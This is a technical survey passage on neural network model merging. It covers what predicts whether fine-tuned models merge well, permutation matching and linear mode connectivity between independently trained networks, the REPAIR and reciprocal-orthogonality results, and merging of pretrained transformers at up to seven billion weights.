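If size and method do not settle the matter, some property of the fine-tuned models might. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, define the mergeability score of a fine-tuned model as its average performance on its own task after merging with randomly chosen partners:

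S(τ) = average over partner sets P of score(θ₀ + merge(τ, P))

In their first experiment, each "task" was a single fact. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 1,931 multiple-choice questions from PopQA, a dataset about people, places and works, with eight options per question. The model got 824 wrong. For each of these, they used LoRA to fine-tune one layer of the model on the relevant Wikipedia page, which corrected 639 answers. They then merged each successful update with 50 others, several times, and recorded how often the answer stayed correct. They used KNOTS, which expresses LoRA updates in a common set of directions before merging.

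Some updates nearly always survived merging and others nearly always failed, so the scores were more spread out than if every merge had the same chance of success. The best predictor was the base model's margin of error, the probability it gave its preferred wrong answer minus the probability it gave the right one. Updates that corrected errors with small margins merged better, which Rahamim and colleagues present as a trend across groups of updates. An update's size and its largest singular value had correlations of only 0.10 and 0.09 with the score.

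A simple calculation suggests why corrections of narrow misses survive merging more easily. Suppose that correcting an answer requires a shift of g, that fine-tuning supplies a shift of s, and that merging leaves a fraction c of it. The correction survives if c · s > g. With s = 0.4, correcting a narrow miss of g = 0.1 requires more than a quarter of the shift to remain, while correcting a miss of g = 0.3 requires more than three-quarters. The highly mergeable updates also produced larger improvements during training, as we would expect from this account. On this view, knowledge in the base model helps because it leaves less for the update to do, not because it protects the update from interference.

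The second experiment used 81 LoRA versions of Mistral-7B, each at least 99 percent accurate on its own language task, and merged each with ten others. Scores after merging were higher on tasks where the base model was already accurate. This is partly because the score measures total accuracy. If merging erased every update, the merged model would have the base model's accuracy, and those tasks would still score highest. A fairer test would measure the share of the improvement that survived.

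The trend also depends on how the models are merged. It held for KNOTS and TIES but disappeared when the team averaged the LoRA updates for single facts. Almost every update then either always survived or always failed, which left few intermediate cases to compare. The trend held under plain averaging when the team fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA.

When averaging models, Rahamim and colleagues gave more weight to those trained on tasks that the base model did badly. In a trial with four tasks, the merged model kept more of what had been learned on the two weak tasks and lost little on the other two. A user can estimate base-model accuracy without merging anything, so this rule would be practical if it holds more widely.

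### Properties of a pair

Rahamim and colleagues describe mergeability as mostly a property of the update itself. When they merged updates that had a perfect score with partners from different score groups, the accuracy of the perfect-scoring updates hardly changed.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, argue that how well a model merges depends on which model it is merged with and on the merging method. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on 20 image-classification tasks and merged all 190 pairs of the resulting specialists, using five methods. Before merging each pair, they computed 28 measures of the task vectors, the directions within each layer, and the networks' responses and loss gradients on ten calibration samples per task. They then fitted a weighted sum of these measures to correlate as closely as possible with the merged model's accuracy relative to that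 of the two specialists. A penalty pushed the coefficients of unhelpful measures toward zero.

To test the predictions, they held out every pair involving one task, fitted the weights on the remaining pairs, and repeated this for each task. The table shows the average held-out correlation for CLIP ViT-B/16 and the correlations of four single measures across all pairs.

| Measure | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE | Task Singular Vectors |
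|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between task vectors | 0.030 | 0.015 | −0.001 | 0.039 | 0.082 |
| Distance between encoder gradients | −0.257 | −0.099 | −0.061 | −0.246 | −0.111 |
| Overlap of weakest input directions | 0.009 | 0.211 | 0.281 | −0.007 | −0.079 |
| Dot product of average activations | 0.450 | 0.094 | −0.083 | 0.447 | 0.572 |
| Weighted combination, held-out tasks | 0.589 | 0.445 | 0.463 | 0.596 | 0.627 |

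The combined score is useful for ranking pairs but leaves much of the variation in merged accuracy unexplained. A correlation of 0.445 accounts for about a fifth of that variation, and the best result, 0.699 for plain averaging on the smaller ViT-B/32, accounts for about half. For Task Singular Vectors, the activation dot product alone predicts merged accuracy almost as well as the combined score.

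Some measures predict success for one merging method and failure for another. In the fitted combinations, overlap between the task vectors' weakest input directions predicts success for TIES and failure for Task Singular Vectors, while similarity between the task vectors' singular values predicts the reverse. The measures' weights agreed in sign between methods 79 percent of the time on average, but only 57 percent of the time between TIES and Task Singular Vectors.

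The most consistent predictor was the distance between encoder gradients. This is the length of the difference between the two models' loss gradients with respect to their image encoder weights. A larger distance predicted worse merging in all ten combinations of method and CLIP model. Omitting all the gradient measures lowered the average held-out correlation by 0.149 on ViT-B/16 and 0.131 on ViT-B/32, more than omitting any other group. But the distance is a weak predictor on its own, as the table shows. Correlations of this size cannot establish that any of the stable measures is necessary, although Zhou and colleagues call them "necessary but not sufficient".

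Plain averaging and task arithmetic shared only two of their five most influential measures, even though the methods differ only in the scaling coefficient. Some of the apparent dependence on method must therefore be dependence on that coefficient, which also complicates the comparison by Hitit and colleagues. The evidence also comes entirely from pairs of image classifiers, so its relevance to larger merges of language models is uncertain.

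### Tasks that fail under every method

Cao and colleagues attribute merging failures to the tasks being merged. They define merging loss as the merged model's score divided by the specialist's, minus one, and call severe losses "merging collapse". The table shows the loss, in percent, for six of the eight tasks they merged on Qwen2.5 7B.

| Task | Plain average | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | −1.6 | −1.7 | −100.0 |
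| RTE (whether one text implies another) | −2.0 | −0.4 | −47.0 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | −4.2 | −27.7 | −100.0 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | −15.9 | −37.0 | −64.1 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | −28.2 | −28.2 | −28.2 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | −75.0 | −78.6 | −44.6 |

In the statistical tests, the choice of task had a significant effect on the loss and the choice of method did not. The results on QQP and WNLI fit this finding, since all the methods did badly on both. On CoLA, however, the method clearly mattered, because the loss ranged from 4 to 100 percent across methods.

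The two consistent failures may also have simpler explanations than lost knowledge. On QQP, several merges scored exactly 63.2 percent, about what a model would score by labeling every question pair "not a duplicate." On WNLI, where each question has two possible answers, the averaged model scored 19.7 percent, far worse than guessing, so it may have been giving systematically wrong or invalid answers. WNLI's standard evaluation set also has only 71 questions.

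These eight tasks were always merged together, so the results cannot show whether this particular combination caused the losses or whether some tasks are fragile in any combination. A second experiment merged 25 random groups of eight LoRA models, drawn from the same Mistral-7B collection that Rahamim and colleagues used. In about two-thirds of the groups, the worst loss exceeded 30 percent, and only one group stayed within 10 percent of the original models.

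To explain the losses, Cao and colleagues compared conflicts between weights with conflicts between hidden states, the signals inside the network. They report that collapse correlates strongly with incompatible hidden states but only minimally with any of four weight measures: the relative size of the difference between two task vectors, the share of positions with opposite signs, the part of the difference at those positions, and the average cosine similarity. Measuring hidden states requires running the specialists on sample inputs, but not merging them.

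Their theory gives this a geometric form. Let Δ be the largest distance between the specialists' hidden states, which have d dimensions. Under an assumption they call Locally Modified Components, they state that no convex merge, meaning one that stays between the specialists, can achieve a distortion below

Δ² · d / (2(d + 1))

The limit is close to Δ²/2 when d is large. If distortion means the squared distance to the farthest specialist, this limit cannot hold for every set of models, because the midpoint between two hidden states a distance Δ apart has a squared distance of only Δ²/4 from each. The expression matches Jung's theorem, which gives the radius of a ball large enough to contain any set of diameter Δ, so it describes the least favorable arrangement. For n hidden states that are all Δ apart, the best achievable value is Δ²(n − 1)/(2n), or 0.25Δ² for two models and 0.44Δ² for eight.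 The geometry supports the idea that widely separated hidden states are hard to reconcile, and that adding models makes it harder, but it doesn't show how much distortion a task can tolerate before the answers change.

### How far the explanations fit together

In all three studies, simple comparisons of weights predicted little about merging success. The cosine between task vectors was almost useless for both image classifiers and language models, and the size of an update predicted little about single facts in the study by Rahamim and colleagues. Measures of what the networks do with actual inputs worked better in all three.

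Researchers disagree about whether mergeability belongs to a model, a pair or a task, but the design of each experiment favors its own answer. Rahamim and colleagues average over random partners, which hides the effect of any one partner, and their test with varied partners used the most robust updates. Zhou and colleagues use only measures of pairs, so their method could not detect a property intrinsic to a single model. A more direct test would use their 190 results to estimate a separate effect for each model and see how much variation between pairs remains.

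Base-model knowledge could also explain some of the failures that Cao and colleagues attribute to incompatible tasks. The fragile tasks may be those on which the base model starts far from the right answers. Both teams used the same LoRA collection, so comparing base accuracy with the loss in each group would be a practical test.

A failed merge does not show that one network cannot do all the tasks. Yang and colleagues found better multi-task models outside the span of the task vectors. They describe staying inside that span as implicit regularization, meaning it narrows the choice of solutions without being part of the training objective.

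They also saw gains from dropping the restriction with methods other than plain task arithmetic. On nine image tasks with CLIP ViT-B/32, training the merged weights on the held-out data added 19.8 points for TIES, 17.8 for DARE and 9.1 for Task Singular Vectors. For three small Qwen3 models and Llama-3.2-1B, the same approach beat the best coefficients they found on four language tasks, including medical diagnosis and sorting banking queries. Suitable weights therefore existed near merges that performed much worse, but finding them took labeled examples and further training.

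## Can networks trained from different random starts be merged?

Fine-tuned models can often be merged because their shared base model has already fixed the role of each hidden unit. Networks trained from different random weights don't share these roles, and averaging their weights directly usually produces a network that performs badly. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the order of the units is the main obstacle. Informally, they proposed that most networks trained by SGD belong to a set whose members' hidden units can be reordered so that no loss barrier remains between any two members.

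The formal version applies to networks above some minimum width. It posits a set S of solutions and a rule Q that gives each solution a reordering, such that

barrier(Q(A) applied to A, B) ≈ 0 for all A and B in S

and SGD ends up in S with high probability. If the conjecture is right, the many separate basins that training can reach are essentially one basin, repeated once for every ordering of the units.

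Entezari and colleagues proved a related result for untrained networks with one hidden layer. For two random networks with d inputs and h hidden units, the hidden units can be reordered so that interpolating the weights gives nearly the same output as interpolating the two networks' outputs. The error is of order h^(−1/(2d+4)), ignoring logarithmic factors. For an image of 784 pixels, the exponent is −1/1572, so halving the bound takes 2^1572 times as many hidden units. The theorem shows how reordering could remove a barrier, but it gives no useful guarantee at realistic widths.

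Their main evidence came from experiments on more than 3,000 trained networks. They compared the barriers between independently trained networks with the barriers between random reorderings of a single network, where an ordering that removes the barrier certainly exists. The two sets of barriers were very similar across widths, depths and datasets, and stayed similar after a randomized search for better orderings. The search removed the barrier for some small networks that classify handwritten digits. For deep networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet18, it failed to find even the orderings known to exist, and both sets of barriers stayed near the level of random guessing. The similarity is weak evidence in those cases, because almost any serious mismatch between two networks would produce a barrier of that size.

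### Matching similar units

Weight matching became practical for large networks when Ainsworth and colleagues reduced it to a series of assignment problems. Solving an assignment problem means finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, for example between ten workers and ten jobs. Standard algorithms solve each one quickly and exactly.

Matching the units of the two small networks that compute |x| takes only one assignment problem. Network A has input weights (1, −1), network B has input weights (−1, 1), and both have output weights (1, 1). The score for a pair of units is the product of their input weights plus the product of their output weights.

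| | B's first unit | B's second unit |
|---|---|---|
| A's first unit | −1 + 1 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| A's second unit | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 + 1 = 0 |

Keeping B's order gives a total of 0 and swapping its units gives 4, so the algorithm swaps them. Maximizing this total is the same as minimizing the distance between the two sets of weights, because reordering B does not change the length of its weight vector.

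With more than one hidden layer, the scores in each layer depend on the order of the units in the layers next to it. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best ordering for all layers together is NP-hard, and that no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best. They settle for improving one layer at a time:

1. Start with B's units in their existing order.
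2. Choose a hidden layer and hold the order of all the others fixed.
3. Score every pair of units, one from A and one from B, by the dot product of their input weights plus the dot product of their output weights.
4. Solve the assignment problem and reorder B's layer accordingly.
5. Go through the remaining layers in random order, and repeat until no change raises the total.

In matrix form, the scores for layer ℓ are the entries of

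W_ℓᴬ P_(ℓ−1) (W_ℓᴮ)ᵀ + (W_(ℓ+1)ᴬ)ᵀ P_(ℓ+1) W_(ℓ+1)ᴮ

where the P matrices record the current orderings of the neighboring layers. The procedure always terminates, usually within seconds or a few minutes, but it can stop at an ordering that is not the best one. It needs no data. In a ResNet, where several layers add their outputs to a common signal, all of those layers must share one ordering.

Activation matching runs the same inputs through both networks and pairs the units whose responses, rather than weights, are most alike. If the columns of Zᴬ and Zᴮ hold a layer's responses to each input, the best ordering P minimizes the summed squared difference between Zᴬ and PZᴮ. This is an ordinary assignment problem that can be solved independently for each layer, but the method needs data. Another method learns the ordering by directly minimizing the loss of the averaged network. It gave the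 best results by a small margin, but Crisostomi notes that it requires an extra training phase.

On handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier. After matching by weights, the averaged network had a lower test loss than either original. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ResNet-20s of normal width still had a barrier after matching, but it shrank as the networks grew wider and eventually reached zero. Ainsworth and colleagues were the first to show this for independently trained ResNets. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports a required width of 32 times normal for ResNet-20 and four times normal for VGG-16. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67 percent.

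Greater width does not always lower the barrier. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu study networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate another network. They show that the barrier after reordering falls, rises and falls again as width increases, a pattern called double descent. Entezari and colleagues had seen a similar peak without reordering, at about the width where a network is just large enough to fit its training data.

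### Shrinking activations

Earlier results from optimal-transport fusion seemed to contradict these. Sidak Pal Singh and Martin Jaggi introduced the method in 2020. It can match a unit in one network to a weighted mixture of units in the other, which includes one-to-one matching as a special case. Yet averaging the weights of two ResNet18s matched this way gave only 77 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with more than 93 percent for the original networks.

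Jordan and colleagues traced the contradiction to the way the networks normalize their signals. Averaging two units whose responses differ produces a weaker response, because their ups and downs partly cancel. If both responses have variance v and their correlation is c, the variance of their average is

½(1 + c)v

At the typical correlation of about 0.4 between matched units, this leaves 0.7v, a loss of 30 percent. The calculation is exact only in the first layer, but the loss appears to compound through later layers. If every layer kept 70 percent of the variance it received, less than 3 percent would remain after ten layers. In VGG and ResNet50 networks, the variance in the final layers was less than a tenth of its normal value. In a plain 35-layer network, it fell almost to zero, so the last layers gave nearly the same response to every image.

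REPAIR, their correction, rescales the merged network unit by unit:

1. Record the mean and standard deviation of each unit's response in both original networks.
2. Run about 5,000 training examples through the merged network and measure the same statistics there.
3. Rescale and shift each unit so that its mean and standard deviation lie between those of the originals, in the same proportions as the weights.
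4. Absorb these changes into the existing weights and biases, so that the architecture stays the same.

The table gives the accuracy of the midpoint after matching, in percent.

| Network | Dataset | Before REPAIR | After REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0 | 94.1 |
| ResNet20, 8 times normal width, batch normalization | CIFAR-10 | 32.3 | 94.4 |
| ResNet20, 8 times normal width, layer normalization | CIFAR-10 | 90.3 | 93.2 |
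| ResNet18 | ImageNet | below 1 | 41.1 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | below 1 | 56.5 |
| ResNet50, double width | ImageNet | below 1 | 64.2 |

The conflicting results come from different normalization methods, as the two ResNet20 rows show. Batch normalization rescales signals with statistics stored during training, which no longer fit the merged network. Layer normalization computes new statistics for every input, so it restores some of the lost variance as the signal passes through. Singh and Jaggi used batch normalization, while Ainsworth and colleagues replaced it with layer normalization. This replacement lowers accuracy, as ordinary ResNet20s reached 93.6 percent with batch normalization and 92.4 percent with layer normalization.

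REPAIR also made it possible to merge deeper networks. Averages of plain networks trained on handwritten digits stayed above 90 percent accuracy with up to six layers when uncorrected, and with up to 27 layers when corrected with a simpler version of REPAIR. On ImageNet, however, the merged ResNet50 was still 20.1 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and the double-width version was 12.9 points less accurate. Rescaling restores the strength of the averaged signal but does not make the two averaged features the same.

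The correction also complicates the evidence for the conjecture, because a rescaled network no longer lies on the straight line between the two originals. Its success therefore does not show that they are linearly mode connected. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that, at practical widths, a correction of this kind seems necessary unless the network uses layer normalization.

### Where matching fails

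Ainsworth and colleagues list several cases besides narrow networks in which their methods fail, including VGG networks trained on handwritten digits, some plain networks trained with an unsuitable learning rate, and ConvNeXt, an image architecture with comparatively few ways to reorder its units. For narrow networks, the experiments cannot show whether the search misses a good ordering or none exists, because there are too many orderings to check. For the same reason, a failed search cannot disprove the conjecture for a network of realistic width.

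Matching also fails early in training. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the fact that weight comparisons depend on large weights, which appear only later. The lower layers become matchable before the upper ones. An ordering of the units computed from the untrained networks did not reduce the barrier between the trained ones, but an ordering computed after training brought the barrier close to zero at each earlier stage of the same two runs. The correspondence between the units therefore seems to exist well before comparing the weights can reveal it.

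The same team found that the correspondence can also be used in pruning, which removes weights from a network. They pruned one network, reordered the record of which weights remained to match a second network, and applied it to that network at the start of its training. The second network then trained to the same accuracy as an unpruned one. Because this test does not involve averaging, it provides separate evidence that matching identifies units with similar roles.

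Networks trained on different data are harder to match. Ainsworth and colleagues divided CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into two parts. Each part had 80 percent of the images from one half of the classes and 20 percent of those from the other half. They trained a network on each part and merged the two. The merged network had a lower test loss than either original but no higher accuracy, and an ensemble of the two originals did better. In a similar experiment with REPAIR, Jordan and colleagues lowered the best test loss from 1.73 to 1.30, partly because their original networks were better. In both experiments each network was trained on images from every class, so the two could be expected to learn similar features.

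### More than two networks

Merging three or more networks requires ordering their units so that all the networks line up at once. Matching the units of network A to B, B to C, and C to A separately can give inconsistent pairings. For example, A's first unit might pair with B's first, and B's first with C's first, but C's first with A's second. No ordering of the units satisfies all three pairings.

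Cycle consistency rules out such conflicts by requiring that the matches around any loop lead back to the unit where they began. One way to guarantee it is to give each network its own reordering into a common arrangement. If Q(A) and Q(B) are these reorderings, the match that carries B's units to A's is

P(A, B) = Q(A)⁻¹ Q(B)

Going from C to B and then to A gives Q(A)⁻¹Q(B)Q(B)⁻¹Q(C), which is the same as going from C to A directly.

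Sharma and colleagues define two versions of the conjecture. Weak linear connectivity allows a different reordering for each pair of networks, while strong linear connectivity requires each network to have one reordering that connects it to all the others. Only the strong version would put all the reordered networks in a single basin, and the earlier experiments had tested only pairs. They found that barriers among three networks shrink as width increases, and they conjecture that strong connectivity holds for sufficiently wide networks.

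*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) describes two methods for larger groups of networks. C²M³ (Crisostomi and colleagues, 2024) optimizes all layers jointly, minimizing the distances between all pairs of networks while enforcing cycle consistency. STE-MM (2025) learns the orderings by training. It produced groups with small barriers between every pair and an average with a low loss, which supports the strong version for the networks tested.

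### Keeping the two computations apart

Matching is meant to put similar units in the same positions. Merging can also succeed when the two networks use different positions and hardly affect each other. For example, the networks that compute |x| could each have four units, with A using the first two and B the last two.

| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = −2 |
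|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| B | (0, 0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Average of A and B | (½, −½, −½, ½) | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of A and B | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 |

The average returns half of |x| and the sum returns twice |x|, so doubling the first or halving the second gives |x| exactly. The units don't need to be reordered, but each network has to leave half of its units idle.

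*Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that very wide networks come close to this situation without any special design. The condition that makes it possible is reciprocal orthogonality. Let aᴬ and aᴮ be the outputs of one layer in the two networks for the same input, and Wᴬ and Wᴮ the weights of the next layer. The networks satisfy reciprocal orthogonality if

Wᴬaᴮ = 0 and Wᴮaᴬ = 0

at every hidden layer, so that each network's weights ignore the other's signals. This is different from orthogonality between task vectors, which compares two sets of weights and involves no signals.

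Suppose that averaging has worked so far, and the merged layer's output is ½(aᴬ + aᴮ). The next layer's weights are ½(Wᴬ + Wᴮ), and multiplying the two gives

¼(Wᴬaᴬ + Wᴬaᴮ + Wᴮaᴬ + Wᴮaᴮ) = ¼(Wᴬaᴬ + Wᴮaᴮ)

The two middle products are the cross terms, in which one network's weights act on the other's signals. Reciprocal orthogonality makes them zero, leaving the sum of the two networks' separate computations.

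ReLU must also preserve that sum, which it does not do in general. For example, ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, while ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3. ReLU does preserve the sum at any unit that receives a signal from only one of the two networks. In very wide networks, most units receive almost no signal, and the active units of two independently trained networks overlap less as width increases. Even without this separation, applying ReLU to the sum of two random vectors with many entries gives nearly the same result as applying it to each vector and then adding, with a cosine similarity of about 0.93.

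If both conditions hold and the network has no biases, layer ℓ of the merged network outputs (½)^ℓ times the sum of the two networks' outputs at that layer. The merged network therefore predicts the same class as an ensemble that averages the two networks' raw outputs. But its outputs shrink with depth, to 1/1024 of the sum in a ten-layer network, so the predicted probabilities are nearly equal and the loss is high even when accuracy is good. Temperature calibration corrects the scale by multiplying all the outputs by one constant, chosen on held-out data, without changing any predicted class.

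The experiments used plain networks with 8,192 units per hidden layer, VGG-11 at 16 times its normal width, and ResNet-20 at 32 times. On CIFAR-10, averaging without reordering lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points for VGG-11 and 2.7 for ResNet-20. Matching units by their weights first led to larger losses of 7.0 and 5.1 points, though these varied considerably between pairs of networks. Shuffling one network's units at random before merging did no serious harm. This fits the idealized picture, in which two small groups of active units rarely overlap in a very large layer, whatever their order.

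To be merged, the networks need low-rank weights as well as width. Low-rank means that each layer responds to few directions in its input and writes to few directions in its output. Strong weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights toward zero during training, encourages this. When the team reduced the penalty from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20. Widening also makes the networks much larger, since making every layer 16 times wider multiplies the number of weights between two such layers by 256.

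Greater width makes it easier to match similar units and also easier to keep different ones apart. The disappearance of a barrier between very wide networks after matching is therefore good evidence for the original conjecture only if the barrier remains when the same networks are averaged without matching.

### Reordering to reduce overlap

If keeping the computations apart is what matters, a search can look for orderings that do so in narrower networks. Ito and colleagues developed such a search. For each hidden layer, it chooses the reordering P of B's units that minimizes the average size of the cross terms:

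‖WᴬPaᴮ‖² + ‖WᴮPᵀaᴬ‖²

The version that uses activations estimates this average using 450 to 540 unlabeled calibration images. Another version needs only the weights. It treats ReLU as if it left every signal unchanged and replaces each layer's activations with the weights that produce them.

Each layer can be solved separately, but P appears twice in each squared term, so this is a quadratic assignment problem, which is much harder than an ordinary assignment problem. The search allows fractional pairings, in which a unit can be divided among several positions. Each step solves an ordinary assignment problem to find a promising ordering and moves part of the way toward it. Finally, the search rounds the result to a one-to-one ordering. The time per step grows with the cube of the layer's width.

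The table shows the averaged networks' mean accuracy over three pairs, in percent. The plain networks had 512 units per hidden layer. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

| Network and dataset | Original networks | No reordering | Matching by weights | Less overlap, from weights | Less overlap, from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, MNIST | 97.58 | 93.42 | 97.58 | 96.66 | 97.09 |
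| Plain network, Fashion-MNIST | 87.87 | 72.51 | 82.90 | 85.45 | 85.11 |
| VGG-11, normal width, CIFAR-10 | 86.72 | 60.92 | 80.42 | 87.12 | 86.98 |
| ResNet-20, 16 times, CIFAR-10 | 91.88 | 82.84 | 85.32 | 89.54 | 92.00 |
| VGG-11, 2 times, CIFAR-100 | 65.59 | 37.88 | 54.18 | 65.04 | 64.56 |
| ResNet-20, 32 times, CIFAR-100 | 74.49 | 61.43 | 61.38 | 70.18 | 73.21 |

Reducing overlap beat matching by weights everywhere except on MNIST. The clearest advance is the VGG-11 result on CIFAR-10, because the merged network kept the originals' accuracy at normal width. The ResNets still had to be 16 or 32 times wider than normal. All the networks were trained with strong weight decay, which favors this kind of merging but may have lowered their accuracy. In experiments by Kiss and colleagues, ResNet-20s that were also 16 times wider than normal reached about 94.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, although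 other training settings differed too.

The same reordering can merge networks that learned different things. To do this, Ito and colleagues added the weights instead of averaging them. When reciprocal orthogonality holds, the merged network's output is the sum of the two networks' outputs, so it does not shrink with depth. On networks trained on the same data, the calibrated loss also stayed low throughout the triangle between A, the reordered B and their sum, so the low-loss region extends beyond the line between the two networks.

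In one test, a network trained on handwritten digits was merged with one trained on clothing. In others, the merged networks had been trained on separate halves of the CIFAR-10 classes. The merged networks were nearly as accurate as the corresponding ensembles, and the merged ResNet-20 was more accurate, at 83.25 percent against the ensemble's 79.51. MuDSC, a 2024 method that matches units by both weights and activations, reached 65.31 percent on the same ResNets. In every test, matching units by weights alone gave lower accuracy than not reordering them. The networks have so few features in common that pairing the most similar units mostly combines unrelated ones.

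The CIFAR-10 task is easier than it may appear because the networks shared five output labels. One label stood for both airplanes and dogs, for example, so the merged network did not have to tell them apart. The ensemble is also a weak baseline, because for every image, one of its two networks was never trained on that image's class. The experiment shows that a single network can hold both computations, but not that it can select which one applies. The number of networks that can be merged this way is presumably limited, since each one uses some of the available directions.

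So far the evidence comes from image classifiers with fairly simple architectures, and transformers have richer symmetries that reordering alone does not cover.

### A small gain near the endpoints

The two ways of merging should behave differently when the merged network is close to one of the originals. If the computations stay separate, each network's influence depends on its share of the weights raised to the power of the depth. In a ten-layer network weighted 90 percent toward A and 10 percent toward B, B's outputs count for less than a billionth as much as A's, so a small step from A toward B should change almost nothing. If similar units share the same positions, B can adjust A's features directly.

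Kiss and colleagues found a small but consistent benefit from moving a network's weights slightly toward those of a matched partner. They trained 100 ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 at each of three widths, divided them into 50 pairs per width, and matched each pair by weights. At 16 times normal width, moving 10 percent of the way toward the partner raised test accuracy by an average of 0.181 percentage points. With smaller steps, the average gain was 0.118 points at eight times normal width and 0.053 at four times. They chose the step sizes on the training data, so the gains don't come from picking the best point on the test set.

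Without matching, the same step at 16 times normal width lowered accuracy by 0.073 points. A step of the same length toward a random point lowered it by only 0.002. Randomly flipping the sign of about half the weight differences also removed the gain. The gain therefore depends on moving toward a matched, trained network, and small weight changes alone do not produce it.

The gain was much larger in damaged networks. After Kiss and colleagues removed 95 percent of the weights, accuracy fell to 74.6 percent. A small step toward the partner then recovered about 1.5 percentage points.

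## Does this extend to large pretrained transformers?

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the additional symmetries of transformers matter for merging. Plain averaging of small transformers trained from different random seeds on the CIFAR-10 photographs gave a barrier of 1.69. Learning the best reordering lowered it to 0.45, and allowing rotations as well lowered it to zero.

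### The symmetries that transformers add

A transformer represents each piece of its input, such as a word or a patch of an image, as a vector. Every layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds the update back. The running total is called the residual stream. Before a layer reads the stream, a normalization step divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. ReLU acts on each entry separately, but this step depends on the vector only through its length and direction, and rotating a vector leaves its length unchanged. For a row vector x and an orthogonal matrix G (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection),

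norm(xG) = norm(x)G

If each matrix W that reads from the stream becomes GᵀW, the rotation cancels:

norm(xG)GᵀW = norm(x)GGᵀW = norm(x)W

The layer therefore computes the same update as before. Multiplying each matrix that writes to the stream by G on the right puts the update in the rotated coordinates. All the layers share one stream, so they must all use the same G. Many transformers use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean and applies learned scales and offsets, but neighboring weights can absorb these extra steps exactly.

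The attention part of a layer moves information between positions in the input and consists of several heads. The layer adds up their outputs, so their order is arbitrary, like that of hidden units. Within a head, a query q comes from one position and a key k from another, and the dot product q·k determines how much the first position draws on the second. Multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix M and the key weights by the inverse transpose of M leaves q·k unchanged.

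For example, q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1) have a dot product of 5, and so do (−1, −2) and (−3, −1). But averaging the two versions of the head gives a query and a key of zero, just as averaging the two networks that compute |x| gave input weights of zero. The same freedom exists between a head's value weights, which select the information to pass on, and its output weights, which write it to the stream.

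### Transformers trained from different seeds

The method of Theus and colleagues starts by comparing weights. It finds the rotation of B's residual stream that brings B's weights closest to A's, which has an exact solution, then pairs up the heads and the feed-forward units. It compares heads by the products of their query and key weights and of their value and output weights, which no choice of M can change. Learned matching then refines the result:

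1. Apply the current rotation and orderings to B.
2. Mix A and B, with λ drawn at random between 0.4 and 0.6.
3. Measure the mixture's training loss on a batch of data.
4. Adjust the rotation and orderings by gradient descent to lower that loss, and repeat.

The table gives the barriers for six-layer image transformers and for a pair of six-layer GPT-2-style language models trained on a collection of books.

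| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching by activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching by weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The image transformers are linearly mode connected after matching, but the language models are not. A language model's loss is the logarithm of its perplexity, so a barrier of 0.41 means perplexity on the line rises to about 1.5 times its level at the endpoints.

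Learning hardly changed the orderings that the weight comparison had found. It mainly adjusted the rotation, mostly by less than 45 degrees. The weight comparison was still essential as a starting point. The barrier for the image models reached zero within one or two passes through the data when learning started from it, but a barrier remained after 15 passes when learning did not. The merging runs took 5 passes for the image models, or 3 percent of the length of the original training, and a quarter of a pass for the language models, or 5 percent.

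### Pretrained models with up to seven billion weights

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied the approach to published models. Their method also learns the matrices M inside each head and draws λ from the whole line instead of the middle fifth. It takes the orderings of heads and feed-forward units from the weight comparison and keeps them fixed.

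Their other change was to transform both models instead of only B, which lowered the barrier for Pythia-160M from 0.27 to 0.18. This seems to make the search easier. It adds no new solutions, because rotating A by G_A and B by G_B gives the same merged function as leaving A alone and rotating B by G_B G_Aᵀ.

Pythia is a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. For each size, Li and Shen merged the model trained on the Pile, a large text collection, with the one trained on a deduplicated version. Their ViT-L pair consists of two large image transformers, one pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection and fine-tuned on ImageNet, the other trained on ImageNet alone. The table gives the barriers they report, with a dash where they give no figure.

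| Pair | Plain averaging | Matching by weights | Learned, one model transformed | Learned, both transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | – | – | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | – | – | 1.53 |

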